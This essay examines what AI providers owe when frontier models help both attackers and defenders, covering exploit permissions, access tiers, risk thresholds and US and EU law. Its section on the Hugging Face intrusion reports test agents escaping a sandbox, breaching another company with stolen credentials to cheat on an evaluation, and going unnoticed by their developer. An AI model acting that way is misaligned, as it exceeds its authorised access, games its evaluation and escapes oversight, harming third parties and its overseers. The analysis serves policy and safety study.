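# What an AI provider owes when attackers and defenders use the same model

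## One model, two kinds of user

Frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time, can read source code, write programs and operate a computer. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run such models on computers they control and sell access over the internet. These companies are the models' providers. Customers often use a model as an agent, which carries out many steps by itself with tools such as a command line or a browser. A hospital's security staff can use an agent to search the hospital's systems for weaknesses, and a criminal who wants to extort money from the hospital can try to do the same. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that attack and defence in computing "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques", so a provider may be selling that knowledge to both attackers and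 defenders.

### From a flaw to a break-in

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that someone can use to break security. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also includes weak security procedures and internal controls in its glossary definition. Vulnerabilities can arise at any point from design to deployment, according to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of security flaws. So a program that was secure when it shipped can become vulnerable when an administrator turns on the wrong option.

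A zero-day is a flaw unknown to anyone who could fix it. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it usually writes a fix (a patch) and publishes a notice. Attackers can still exploit the flaw after that, because anyone can read the notice, compare the old code with the new to find the mistake, and look for systems whose owners have not installed the patch.

An attacker who knows about a vulnerability still needs an exploit, which is code or a method that uses the vulnerability to gain access or control. Writing one can take long, skilled work, because modern systems have protections meant to make single mistakes harmless, and an attacker may have to chain several flaws together. A rough version that only demonstrates the problem is called a "proof of concept". An intrusion begins when someone runs an exploit against a system in use without permission. Much of the work may still remain,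 because the intruder has to find passwords, move to other machines, avoid notice and reach whatever is worth stealing.

Vulnerability researchers mostly work at the start of this path. They look for flaws in a product, often on their own copy, and report them privately to those who can fix them before making them public (coordinated disclosure). A penetration tester attacks one organisation's systems with the owner's permission, exploits some of the weaknesses to see how far an attacker would get, then stops and writes a report. Souppaya and Scarfone (2008), in a guide to security testing for NIST, mention another purpose, which is to check that a system complies with a policy. A red team also has permission, but it imitates a real attacker, often without warning the staff on duty, to learn whether anyone notices. Criminals can take any of these steps. They can also use a published flaw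 that the owner has not yet fixed instead of finding a new one, and they continue past the point where the tester stops.

### The same question about one server

Suppose a company runs a file-transfer server that its clients use to send large documents. The server's maker has announced a flaw and released a patch. A penetration tester hired by the company sees from the version number that nobody has installed the patch. The flaw may still not be exploitable on this server, because the vulnerable feature may be off or another defence may protect it. So the tester gives a model the server's version and settings and asks whether someone could exploit the flaw there. An intruder who found the server while scanning the internet gives the model the same facts and asks the same question.

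A dual-use request is one whose correct answer would help a defender and an attacker equally. A tester can take the answer to the system's owner, who installs the patch, while an intruder can use it to copy the clients' documents. Even a close reading of the request won't distinguish the two users, who may have the same training and use the same phrasing. Only the tester has authorisation, which is the owner's permission to test. That permission has a scope, the list of systems and actions it covers. Professional testers settle both in advance in a document that NIST calls *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, which gives the team authority to carry out defined activities without further requests.

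Permission depends on an agreement between two parties, made outside the conversation. The tester can mention the agreement, but the intruder can just as easily claim to have one. A provider could ask for the signed document, but an intruder can forge it. To check it, the provider would have to work out who owns the server and reach somebody there who knows about the agreement. Learning the customer's real name is of limited help, because the same tester may have permission to test this server but not the one beside it, or to prove that the flaw exists but not to open the clients' files, and the permission may have expired.

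In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the instruction "find vulnerabilities in my code" could lead to a responsible repair or to a break-in. Its rules for Daybreak, its range of security products, therefore depend on authorisation. OpenAI treats dual-use work as abuse when a customer does it with malicious intent, without permission or beyond the permission given, and it limits Daybreak to systems that the customer owns or has explicit permission to test.

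OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) demonstrates how the company handles this. The first prompt was a request for a working proof of concept for a published flaw in web software. With default access, the model declined and offered defensive help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. For a customer whom OpenAI had vetted, it wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. A follow-up prompt named a live target. The model declined that even for the vetted customer, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version that OpenAI offers under stronger verification, built the attack. Neither prompt contained any evidence of who owned the target or what the owner had agreed to, and the answers followed from OpenAI's earlier judgement of the customer.

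Vetting customers is a sensible but imperfect substitute for knowing whether a target's owner has consented. A vetted customer can test systems outside the agreed scope, and an honest tester who has not been vetted gets the same answer as an unknown user. OpenAI wrote that wider access would require more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorisation. An account can reveal a good deal about the user, but less about the target and almost nothing about the target's owner.

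### A hosted model and a program on a disk

When a company sells a program that runs on the buyer's computer, most of its influence ends with the sale. It can turn a buyer away, write conditions into the licence, withhold updates, or add a check that disables unlicensed copies. But it generally does not see what the buyer does with the program, and a buyer who bypasses the check can keep using the copy indefinitely.

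A hosted model runs on the provider's machines or a cloud partner's, and the provider's rules apply to every request and answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes the controls this makes possible. A classifier, a separate automated system that flags or blocks requests or answers, scans conversations for sensitive topics and passes some conversations to a slower reasoning model, which can block the reply. For accounts it considers higher-risk, OpenAI can switch Astra to a setting that declines most dual-use requests. It can also suspend or ban accounts.

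OpenAI's own tests show how much these settings matter. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under default access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a level of access for verified customers. The model was capable of writing the exploits in both cases. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* describes the public version as one that reviews and patches code but refuses to write such exploits. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI was giving Daybreak Blue users the looser setting for Astra only if their organisation had passed a stricter approval and someone had enabled the setting for that request. A provider cannot attach conditions like these to copies of a model already on other people's computers.

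The provider's view still has gaps. A user can spread an attack over several sessions, accounts and products so that each step looks permissible. OpenAI includes this problem in its own account of the threats. If a customer builds a product on the model, the provider may see only that customer's combined traffic unless the customer labels each end user. Even if the provider could read everything the tester and the intruder wrote, it could not tell from that whether the server's owner had consented.

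The comparison also fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Once such a model is released, its developer has about as much control over it as the seller of a program on a disk. OpenAI predicted in February 2026 that many providers would soon offer models with strong security skills, including open-weight ones. An intruder or a tester who is refused by one model may switch to another. This weakens the case for broad refusals but hardly removes it, because the other models may be less capable. OpenAI had already acknowledged that no system can guarantee to prevent all misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses".

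### How much the models can do

The problem would be small if models gave only modest help. As late as April 2025, OpenAI took roughly that view. It wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for deciding when a model needs special safeguards, that its most advanced models could not yet pose a risk of severe harm in areas like cybersecurity, even without safeguards. It defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

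The framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent protection) or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. The worry at this level is that familiar kinds of attack will become much more common. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model.

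A model is Critical if it meets either of two harder conditions. The first is that, given tools, it can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working exploits without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI feared that a single actor could use such a model to cause a catastrophe, for instance by hacking military or industrial systems. A Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development, and OpenAI committed in the 2025 text to halt further development until it had specified adequate ones.

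The line between High and Critical is less clear than the definitions suggest. In December 2025 OpenAI said High includes models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, which sounds a lot like Critical. Critical differs only in its breadth and in the absence of a human. The thresholds may also change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation.

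OpenAI's models went through these levels in under a year. By its account in *Path to Astra* (2026), it released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, then still in development. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September, its first model with that rating, and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In the *Safety overview* (2026) accompanying the release, OpenAI explained that the rating means Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without anyone directing it along the way.

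The best evidence for the rating comes from tests that OpenAI ran on a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. Its experts gave Astra the source code and common research tools but barred themselves from contributing ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the protections in the shipped version. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that version. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours. The experts then had the same model write up the flaws and draft patches.

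Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws, is weaker evidence of its ability. OpenAI suspects that the model's training data included some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and broke in through another that it recalled.

Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. This evidence may fall short of the threshold, which refers to "many" hardened systems, because OpenAI's own expert-led tests describe only one browser and one operating system. The rating looks cautious, which is probably the right way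 to err. The distinction hardly matters for the company with the unpatched file-transfer server, because its server is a much easier target than a hardened browser or operating system.

Irregular also tested the later stages of an intrusion. Astra solved nine of ten long attack scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. In shorter exercises, it found and exploited flaws every time but evaded detection only 52% of the time.

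### What falls to the provider

Before the tester or the intruder uses the model, the provider has to decide which questions about the server the model will answer for anyone, which it will answer for no one, and which it will answer only for people the provider has checked. If it reserves some answers, it has to do the checking and set access tiers, which are levels of access based on how thoroughly it has verified a customer. An approved tester may later lose control of the account or go out of scope, so the provider needs some control over access after approval. When a stronger model is ready, the provider must choose whether to give it to defenders first, and make sure that the flaws it finds reach the people who can fix them. Some attackers will get through anyway, and the provider has to find them among its customers and cut them off. By then it may know something the server's owner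 doesn't, such as that an intruder has already copied the clients' documents. It has to decide whether to warn the owner, what to tell others who could stop the same attacker, and, after that, how much to tell the public.

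## Where a provider's duties come from

An AI provider's duties can come from the law, from its own promises or from ethics. No US statute lists the questions about an unpatched server that a provider must refuse, and OpenAI's permission rule for Daybreak is the company's own policy. A provider without such a rule might still be wrong to help an intruder. Courts can enforce legal duties, while purely moral ones depend on conscience and public pressure. Promises are partly enforceable, since a company can usually rewrite its policies but a state can sue it for misleading the public about them.

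### The moral case for precautions

A provider can foresee that some of its customers will be criminals without knowing which ones. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, so it can hardly treat a break-in by a customer as unforeseeable. The provider also controls the conversation, while the server's owner usually doesn't know it is happening.

Some precautions also cost a provider little. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that people ought to prevent something bad when they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He drew very demanding conclusions from this about giving to the poor, but one can reject those and still think a company should run an inexpensive check on requests for working exploits.

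Refusing to answer a question often hurts honest users. Suppose a share *p* of the people who ask a certain question are attackers and the rest are defenders. Let *h* be the extra harm an attacker does with the answer, and *b* the good a defender does with it. Refusing everyone does more good than harm only if *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *b*. If one asker in a hundred is an attacker, *h* has to be more than 99 times *b*. If something about the account raises the chance that the asker is an attacker to one in two, *h* only has to be greater than *b*.

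Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but the formula helps explain why a warning sign makes such a difference. The argument is vulnerable when the attacker could get an equally good answer from another model, because only extra harm counts and *h* may then be close to zero. Keeping records or checking a customer's identity burdens defenders much less than refusing does, so these measures can be worthwhile even when attackers are rare.

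### The toolmaker's defence

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that when someone freely and deliberately does harm, we normally treat that person's act as the cause, rather than the earlier act of whoever supplied the means. On this view, a knife maker isn't responsible for a stabbing. Similarly, an intruder who copies the clients' documents is responsible for the theft, and the provider merely sold a general-purpose tool.

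The criminal seems mainly to blame, but a supplier who was careless can share the blame. The comparison with a knife also fits an open-weight model better than a hosted one. The provider of a hosted model is more like a locksmith who comes along to the door, because it is involved each time someone uses the model.

An intruder might open a new account, ask one question about the server's version and settings, and give no hint of bad intent. In that case, the toolmaker's defence mostly succeeds. The provider could foresee that somebody would misuse the model, so it had reason to take general precautions, but it had no particular reason to refuse this customer. If it took those precautions and then answered the question, blaming it for the break-in would be harsh.

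Now suppose the same customer has already pasted in a list of the clients' passwords and asked how to copy their files without being noticed, and a classifier has flagged both messages. The provider now has a specific reason to think that this customer, no longer just an anonymous member of a large group, is committing a crime, and it can easily stop helping. The customer's control over the final choice would be a poor excuse for continuing to answer.

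Plaintiffs have made similar arguments about violence. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). In a California case covered in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, the plaintiff claims OpenAI knew a woman's stalker was dangerous. Neither case concerns hacking, and both rest on allegations. But they raise the question, left out of the formula above, of whether a provider with a serious warning has to do more than stop helping.

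### What defenders can claim

If the model refuses to help the hospital's security staff, a flaw can stay open until a criminal finds it. It's less obvious that the provider owes them an answer, since companies don't normally have a duty to sell their best product to everyone who could do good with it.

A provider has a stronger duty to help defenders when it has added to the danger. If its model makes attacks easier, a hospital faces more of them whether or not it is a customer, and the provider can't fairly withhold useful answers from the people who have to deal with those attacks. This supports making defensive help widely available, but it doesn't entitle every self-described tester to a working exploit, because a patch or a check for affected versions may meet most of the need.

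The defenders' claim favours answering the question about the server if there are no warning signs. Warning signs weaken that claim but don't eliminate it, because a genuine penetration tester may also have found the clients' passwords and be trying to avoid notice. Closing an account halfway through an authorised test harms the server's owner. The provider should probably stop the risky work, ask for evidence of permission and review the reply quickly.

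### What US computer-crime law requires people to know

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. It prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It also prohibits knowingly sending code or commands to intentionally cause damage without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not by merely misusing information they were entitled to obtain. A tester with a signed contract may therefore commit a crime by moving from the agreed server to one the contract doesn't cover.

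The provider's staff don't normally commit the break-ins themselves. To convict them as accomplices, a prosecutor would have to prove that they intended to help the crime succeed. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), though a civil case, suggests that providing an ordinary service falls well short of complicity. The family of a terrorist attack victim argued that social media companies had aided the Islamic State by letting it use their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies, though they allegedly knew the group was among their users, had treated it like any other user and had not consciously taken part in the attack.

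An AI provider could argue the same about an unremarkable customer. It would face greater legal risk if its staff knew that a customer was breaking into a particular server and gave that customer special help. Deliberately avoiding such knowledge would also be risky. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Court borrowed a rule from criminal law under which people count as knowing a fact if they believe it highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. But a provider that only fails to read its own alerts may be careless without being a criminal.

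Security researchers sometimes probe systems without the owners' permission. Since May 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. To qualify, researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of system or its users safer. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owners doesn't qualify. The policy applies only to federal prosecutors, so states can still prosecute and owners can still sue.

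OpenAI's rules for Daybreak are stricter than this policy. A researcher who carefully probes a live website without its owner's consent might escape a federal charge and still break OpenAI's requirement of explicit permission. The difference is sensible because a prosecutor judges afterwards, with evidence of what the researcher did, while the provider has to decide beforehand.

### Negligence when someone else commits the crime

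A victim who sues a provider for negligence must show that the provider owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused a loss that the law will compensate. The victim doesn't have to prove that the provider wanted the attack. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for deciding whether a defendant fell short. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. This is close to the moral argument for taking easy precautions. For an AI provider, *B* ought to include the burden on honest users.

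Duty is harder to establish because US courts generally don't make one person responsible for controlling another. They make exceptions when the defendant's own conduct increased the risk, or when the defendant has a special relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told his therapist that he planned to kill a woman, and later killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A provider whose customer describes an attack on a named company has received a similar warning, but a software subscription is very different from psychotherapy, and a court could easily refuse to extend the rule.

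A victim might do better to argue that the provider increased the risk by supplying a capable model without reasonable safeguards. If conduct is careless because it risks criminal misuse, the criminal's choice doesn't automatically free the defendant from liability. The victim in our unpatched server example would still struggle to prove that the model's answer made a difference, because the maker had announced the flaw and other models could have explained it.

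Whether a victim can recover also depends on the type of loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover purely economic losses in negligence, and many companies lose only money and data in a break-in. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue, but not for negligent software design.

States are asking courts to recognise wider duties. According to EPIC, a US privacy group, Florida wants a court to find that OpenAI breached a duty of care to the state's consumers and that its sale of ChatGPT is a public nuisance. That suit concerns harm to users, and a company attacked by someone using the model would have a more distant relationship with the provider. Sellers of exploits and spyware face some further constraints from export controls and lawsuits over what their customers did.

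### Laws written for frontier models

Legislators have mostly avoided deciding whether a provider is legally responsible for a customer's crime, and have instead required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, calls California's SB 53 the first US law to regulate frontier developers. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which it amended in early 2026 to resemble SB 53 more closely.

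The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". Their providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and the code sets precise deadlines that the Act lacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
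| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties and all penalties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million | Providers that put a systemic-risk model on the EU market; the Act presumes such risk above 10²⁵ training operations |
| What they must report | Catastrophic harm; stolen model weights or loss of control leading to death or injury; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Broadly the same incidents | Serious incidents, such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
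| How fast | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay" under the Act; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
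| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The state laws have very high thresholds. Under SB 53, a cyberattack is catastrophic only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A criminal who uses a model to steal documents from one file-transfer server falls far below that threshold. The EU code is a better fit for such a theft, but the breach would still have to be serious. None of these laws requires the provider to warn the server's owner, and anything providers publish about ordinary misuse is voluntary.

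SB 53 gives some promises legal force. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can seek a penalty if the developer fails to follow it. This lets each developer choose much of the standard that applies to it, which may reward vague promises. A comprehensive federal bill had the support of OpenAI and Anthropic but had not passed Congress by mid-November 2026, as Barmann noted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*.

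### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models in a sandbox that should have been isolated from the internet. Agents running on those models escaped. They used stolen credentials and a zero-day to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). California says that about 700 agents attacked the platform and that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days.

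According to a CNBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the models were looking for information that would let them cheat on the evaluation, and that they found it. Hugging Face also thought the agents were after answers to a cybersecurity test. The independent evaluator METR took a slightly different view in August 2026, finding that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. In all three accounts, nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face.

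The known damage was modest. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The failure of oversight was more serious. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and acknowledged in a report on 26 August that the agents had also compromised parts of its research infrastructure.

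A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month.

It is doubtful whether SB 53 required the intrusion to be reported. No account mentions an injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The closest provision covers models that deceive their developer, but it excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it. Lawyers could disagree about whether a hacking test was designed to elicit an escape. So the law's main reporting duty might not cover an attack by hundreds of agents on another company, even though the law was written for these developers.

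### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco under laws older and more general than SB 53. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares.

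Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and testing, and ran the models in an environment with exploitable flaws. In the weeks before the attack, he says, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. That last allegation may be the most damaging if he can prove it, because it would show that OpenAI had a specific warning as well as a general risk to foresee.

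The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked or accessed databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information, and in one case gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. The company told investigators of more than 80 losses of control during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua. The larger number is little guide to how serious the incidents were, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide the details that would settle this. He says it answered his subpoenas with mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

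The deception claim depends on what OpenAI promised the public. Bonta argues that OpenAI repeatedly gave assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure sandboxes, while it broke its own internal policies. If a court agrees, OpenAI will be liable partly because it overstated its precautions. This gives companies an awkward incentive to promise less, since doing so might make them harder to sue on this ground, though the nuisance claim doesn't depend on OpenAI's promises.

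OpenAI says it is being singled out. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, described the behaviour as a challenge that "every major AI lab" has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports published since July, stronger safeguards and a framework for recognising when agents depart from the company's instructions. Boone also quotes the company's promise to keep working with Bonta's office. OpenAI had separately described more isolated test environments, tighter internet restrictions and more monitoring.

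These measures are relevant to whether a judge needs to order further changes. The point about other labs helps OpenAI less. It may be unfair to sue only one company for a failing that others share, but if every major lab knew of the problem, OpenAI could foresee it too.

The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices and abate the nuisance. It also wants restitution, the surrender of related profits, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total up to $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. Even so, an order governing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

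Nuisance may be the harder claim to prove. Hugging Face is one private company, so Bonta has to show a threat to the public, and the complaint refers to power grids, hospitals and banks for that reason. Applying nuisance to modern products has some precedent. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers.

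### When the attacker is the provider's own agent

OpenAI had no criminal customer to blame in the Hugging Face case. Hart and Honoré's principle protects a supplier when another person freely chooses to do harm, but here the only people making choices about the agents worked at OpenAI. Bonta made the same point at a press conference when he said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to ..." (quoted in Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

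OpenAI also had far more control over the test than a provider has over a customer's use of its model. It chose the models, the task, the safeguards and the test environment, and it could have stopped the test at any time. It knew who was asking, and it knew that Hugging Face, which owned the target, had not consented. Better containment would have taken time and money, but it would not have required refusing any hospital or penetration tester. The case therefore lacks most of what makes customer misuse a hard moral problem.

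Criminal law fits this case less well. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access, and California accuses OpenAI of being reckless with public safety, not of intending the break-in. A company whose agents enter several networks by accident is likely to face only civil claims, even though an intruder who uses a model to enter one server may go to prison. That difference is defensible because intent matters to blame, but it means that a provider's duties in such cases come mostly from negligence, consumer law and nuisance.

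The suit therefore has little direct bearing on what a provider owes when a customer attacks someone. A ruling against OpenAI would not make it responsible for every customer who breaks into a system. The ruling might still affect those cases through the evidence about monitoring, since a court that faults a company for missing signs of its own agents' misconduct may be less patient when the company misses signs of a customer's misconduct.

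### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, a week before California sued, OpenAI made new promises by signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Hugging Face, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

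Several commitments address the failures of July. Developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", and to disclose capabilities and known risks. They also recognise the importance of real-time monitoring and of reporting lines that protect their own researchers. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories commit to sharing information and giving early warning, and they see value in timely reports of serious cyber incidents and losses of control.

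CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objects that the declaration is too weak. Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared risk limits, so no agreed level of danger would oblige a company to stop. It also has no deadlines. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them considerable room to decline. On incident reports, the signatories agree only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

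The criticism seems fair, especially since the EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, so the declaration could gain force if those authorities adopt demanding ones. Until then, a provider that discovers an intruder among its customers could wait a month to tell anyone without clearly violating the declaration.

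## Deciding which requests to answer, block or reserve for verified users

A provider should answer an administrator who asks how to install a patch and refuse someone who asks for ransomware. The tester's question about the unpatched server falls between the two. Providers therefore sort requests into ordinary security work, prohibited use and dual-use requests, and they may reserve some dual-use requests for verified customers. OpenAI and Anthropic agree about most of the easy cases but divide the dual-use requests differently.

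### Where Anthropic and OpenAI draw the lines

In July 2026 Anthropic published the categories it uses for Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models. The benign category covers ordinary work such as fixing known flaws, reading logs, responding to an intrusion and taking malware apart to see how it works. The prohibited category includes writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, evading security software and sending stolen data out of a network. Anthropic prohibits these activities mainly because they help attackers far more than defenders. It admits that defenders regularly practise some of them, such as evasion, but thinks the potential harm is too great to allow them.

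Anthropic splits dual-use work by risk. Low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, tend to be defensive, and Anthropic expects to allow many of them. High-risk requests include penetration testing and writing exploits. Professional testers do both every day, and Anthropic says only the context separates their work from an attacker's. It decided to block such requests on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit them to trusted users.

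Requests about the file-transfer server could fall into each category. A request for help installing the patch is benign, and a request to check whether the server has the published flaw is probably low-risk. A request for a working exploit is high-risk, and a request for a way to copy out the clients' documents undetected is prohibited.

OpenAI described its own rules in the July 2026 safety document for its GPT-5.6 models.

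| Request | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Debug a program | Allowed | Allowed |
| Search source code for unknown flaws | Allowed if other widely available models could find them, otherwise blocked | Allowed if a person leads the work; reserved for vetted users if agents do it at scale |
| Analyse malware | Allowed | Vetted users meet fewer blocks |
| Write exploits | Blocked | Chains of exploits reserved for vetted users |
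| Write malware for an attack | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The companies differ most over the search for unknown flaws. Anthropic's rule depends on how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do. This fits the moral argument that only extra harm counts, but it is hard to apply because nobody can be sure how obscure a flaw is before finding it. The boundary also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. OpenAI's rule depends on how independently the model works and at what scale, which a provider can observe more easily. But it may disadvantage a small hospital, because a one-person security team has the most to gain from an agent that works alone.

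OpenAI defines cyber abuse as compromising the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system. Its rule on dual-use work depends on intent and permission, so the same technique can be acceptable for one user and abusive for another. Anthropic's July list prohibited some techniques even for users who had permission. The two approaches differ less in practice, because in May 2026 OpenAI was still blocking credential theft and stealth for the defenders it had vetted.

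Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's position. In October 2026 it revised its *Cyber Verification Program*, which lets approved professionals do security work that its models would otherwise block. Its examples of what it prohibits for everyone are now mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Evading security software isn't listed, and approved red teams may imitate real attackers. But these are only examples, so evasion may still be prohibited in some cases.

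Published categories don't always predict how a provider's system will treat a request. In July, Anthropic called taking malware apart benign, but it warned in an October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* guide that classifiers might interrupt malware analysis for users without approval.

### What happens to a request

If the tester asks for a working exploit for the server, the model may refuse or offer something safer, because its developer trained it to do so. Training alone is fragile, since users can sometimes bypass it with an unusual way of prompting the model, called a jailbreak.

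Classifiers give the provider another chance to stop an answer, and they help most when they catch requests that the model's training missed. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor activity inside the model as it writes. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI tested the whole monitoring system on deliberately difficult examples, including some borderline cases from real traffic. The system flagged 80.6% of the high-risk security examples, and would presumably do better on blatant requests.

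A provider can refuse a flagged request or pass it to a weaker model. Anthropic does the latter with security requests to Fable, as it explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. In its apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, attempts the request by default, and the user sees a notice of the switch. Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse. The classifiers that flag requests check everything Fable reads, including files and search results, so an investigator who uploads a suspicious file may trigger a block without typing anything alarming.

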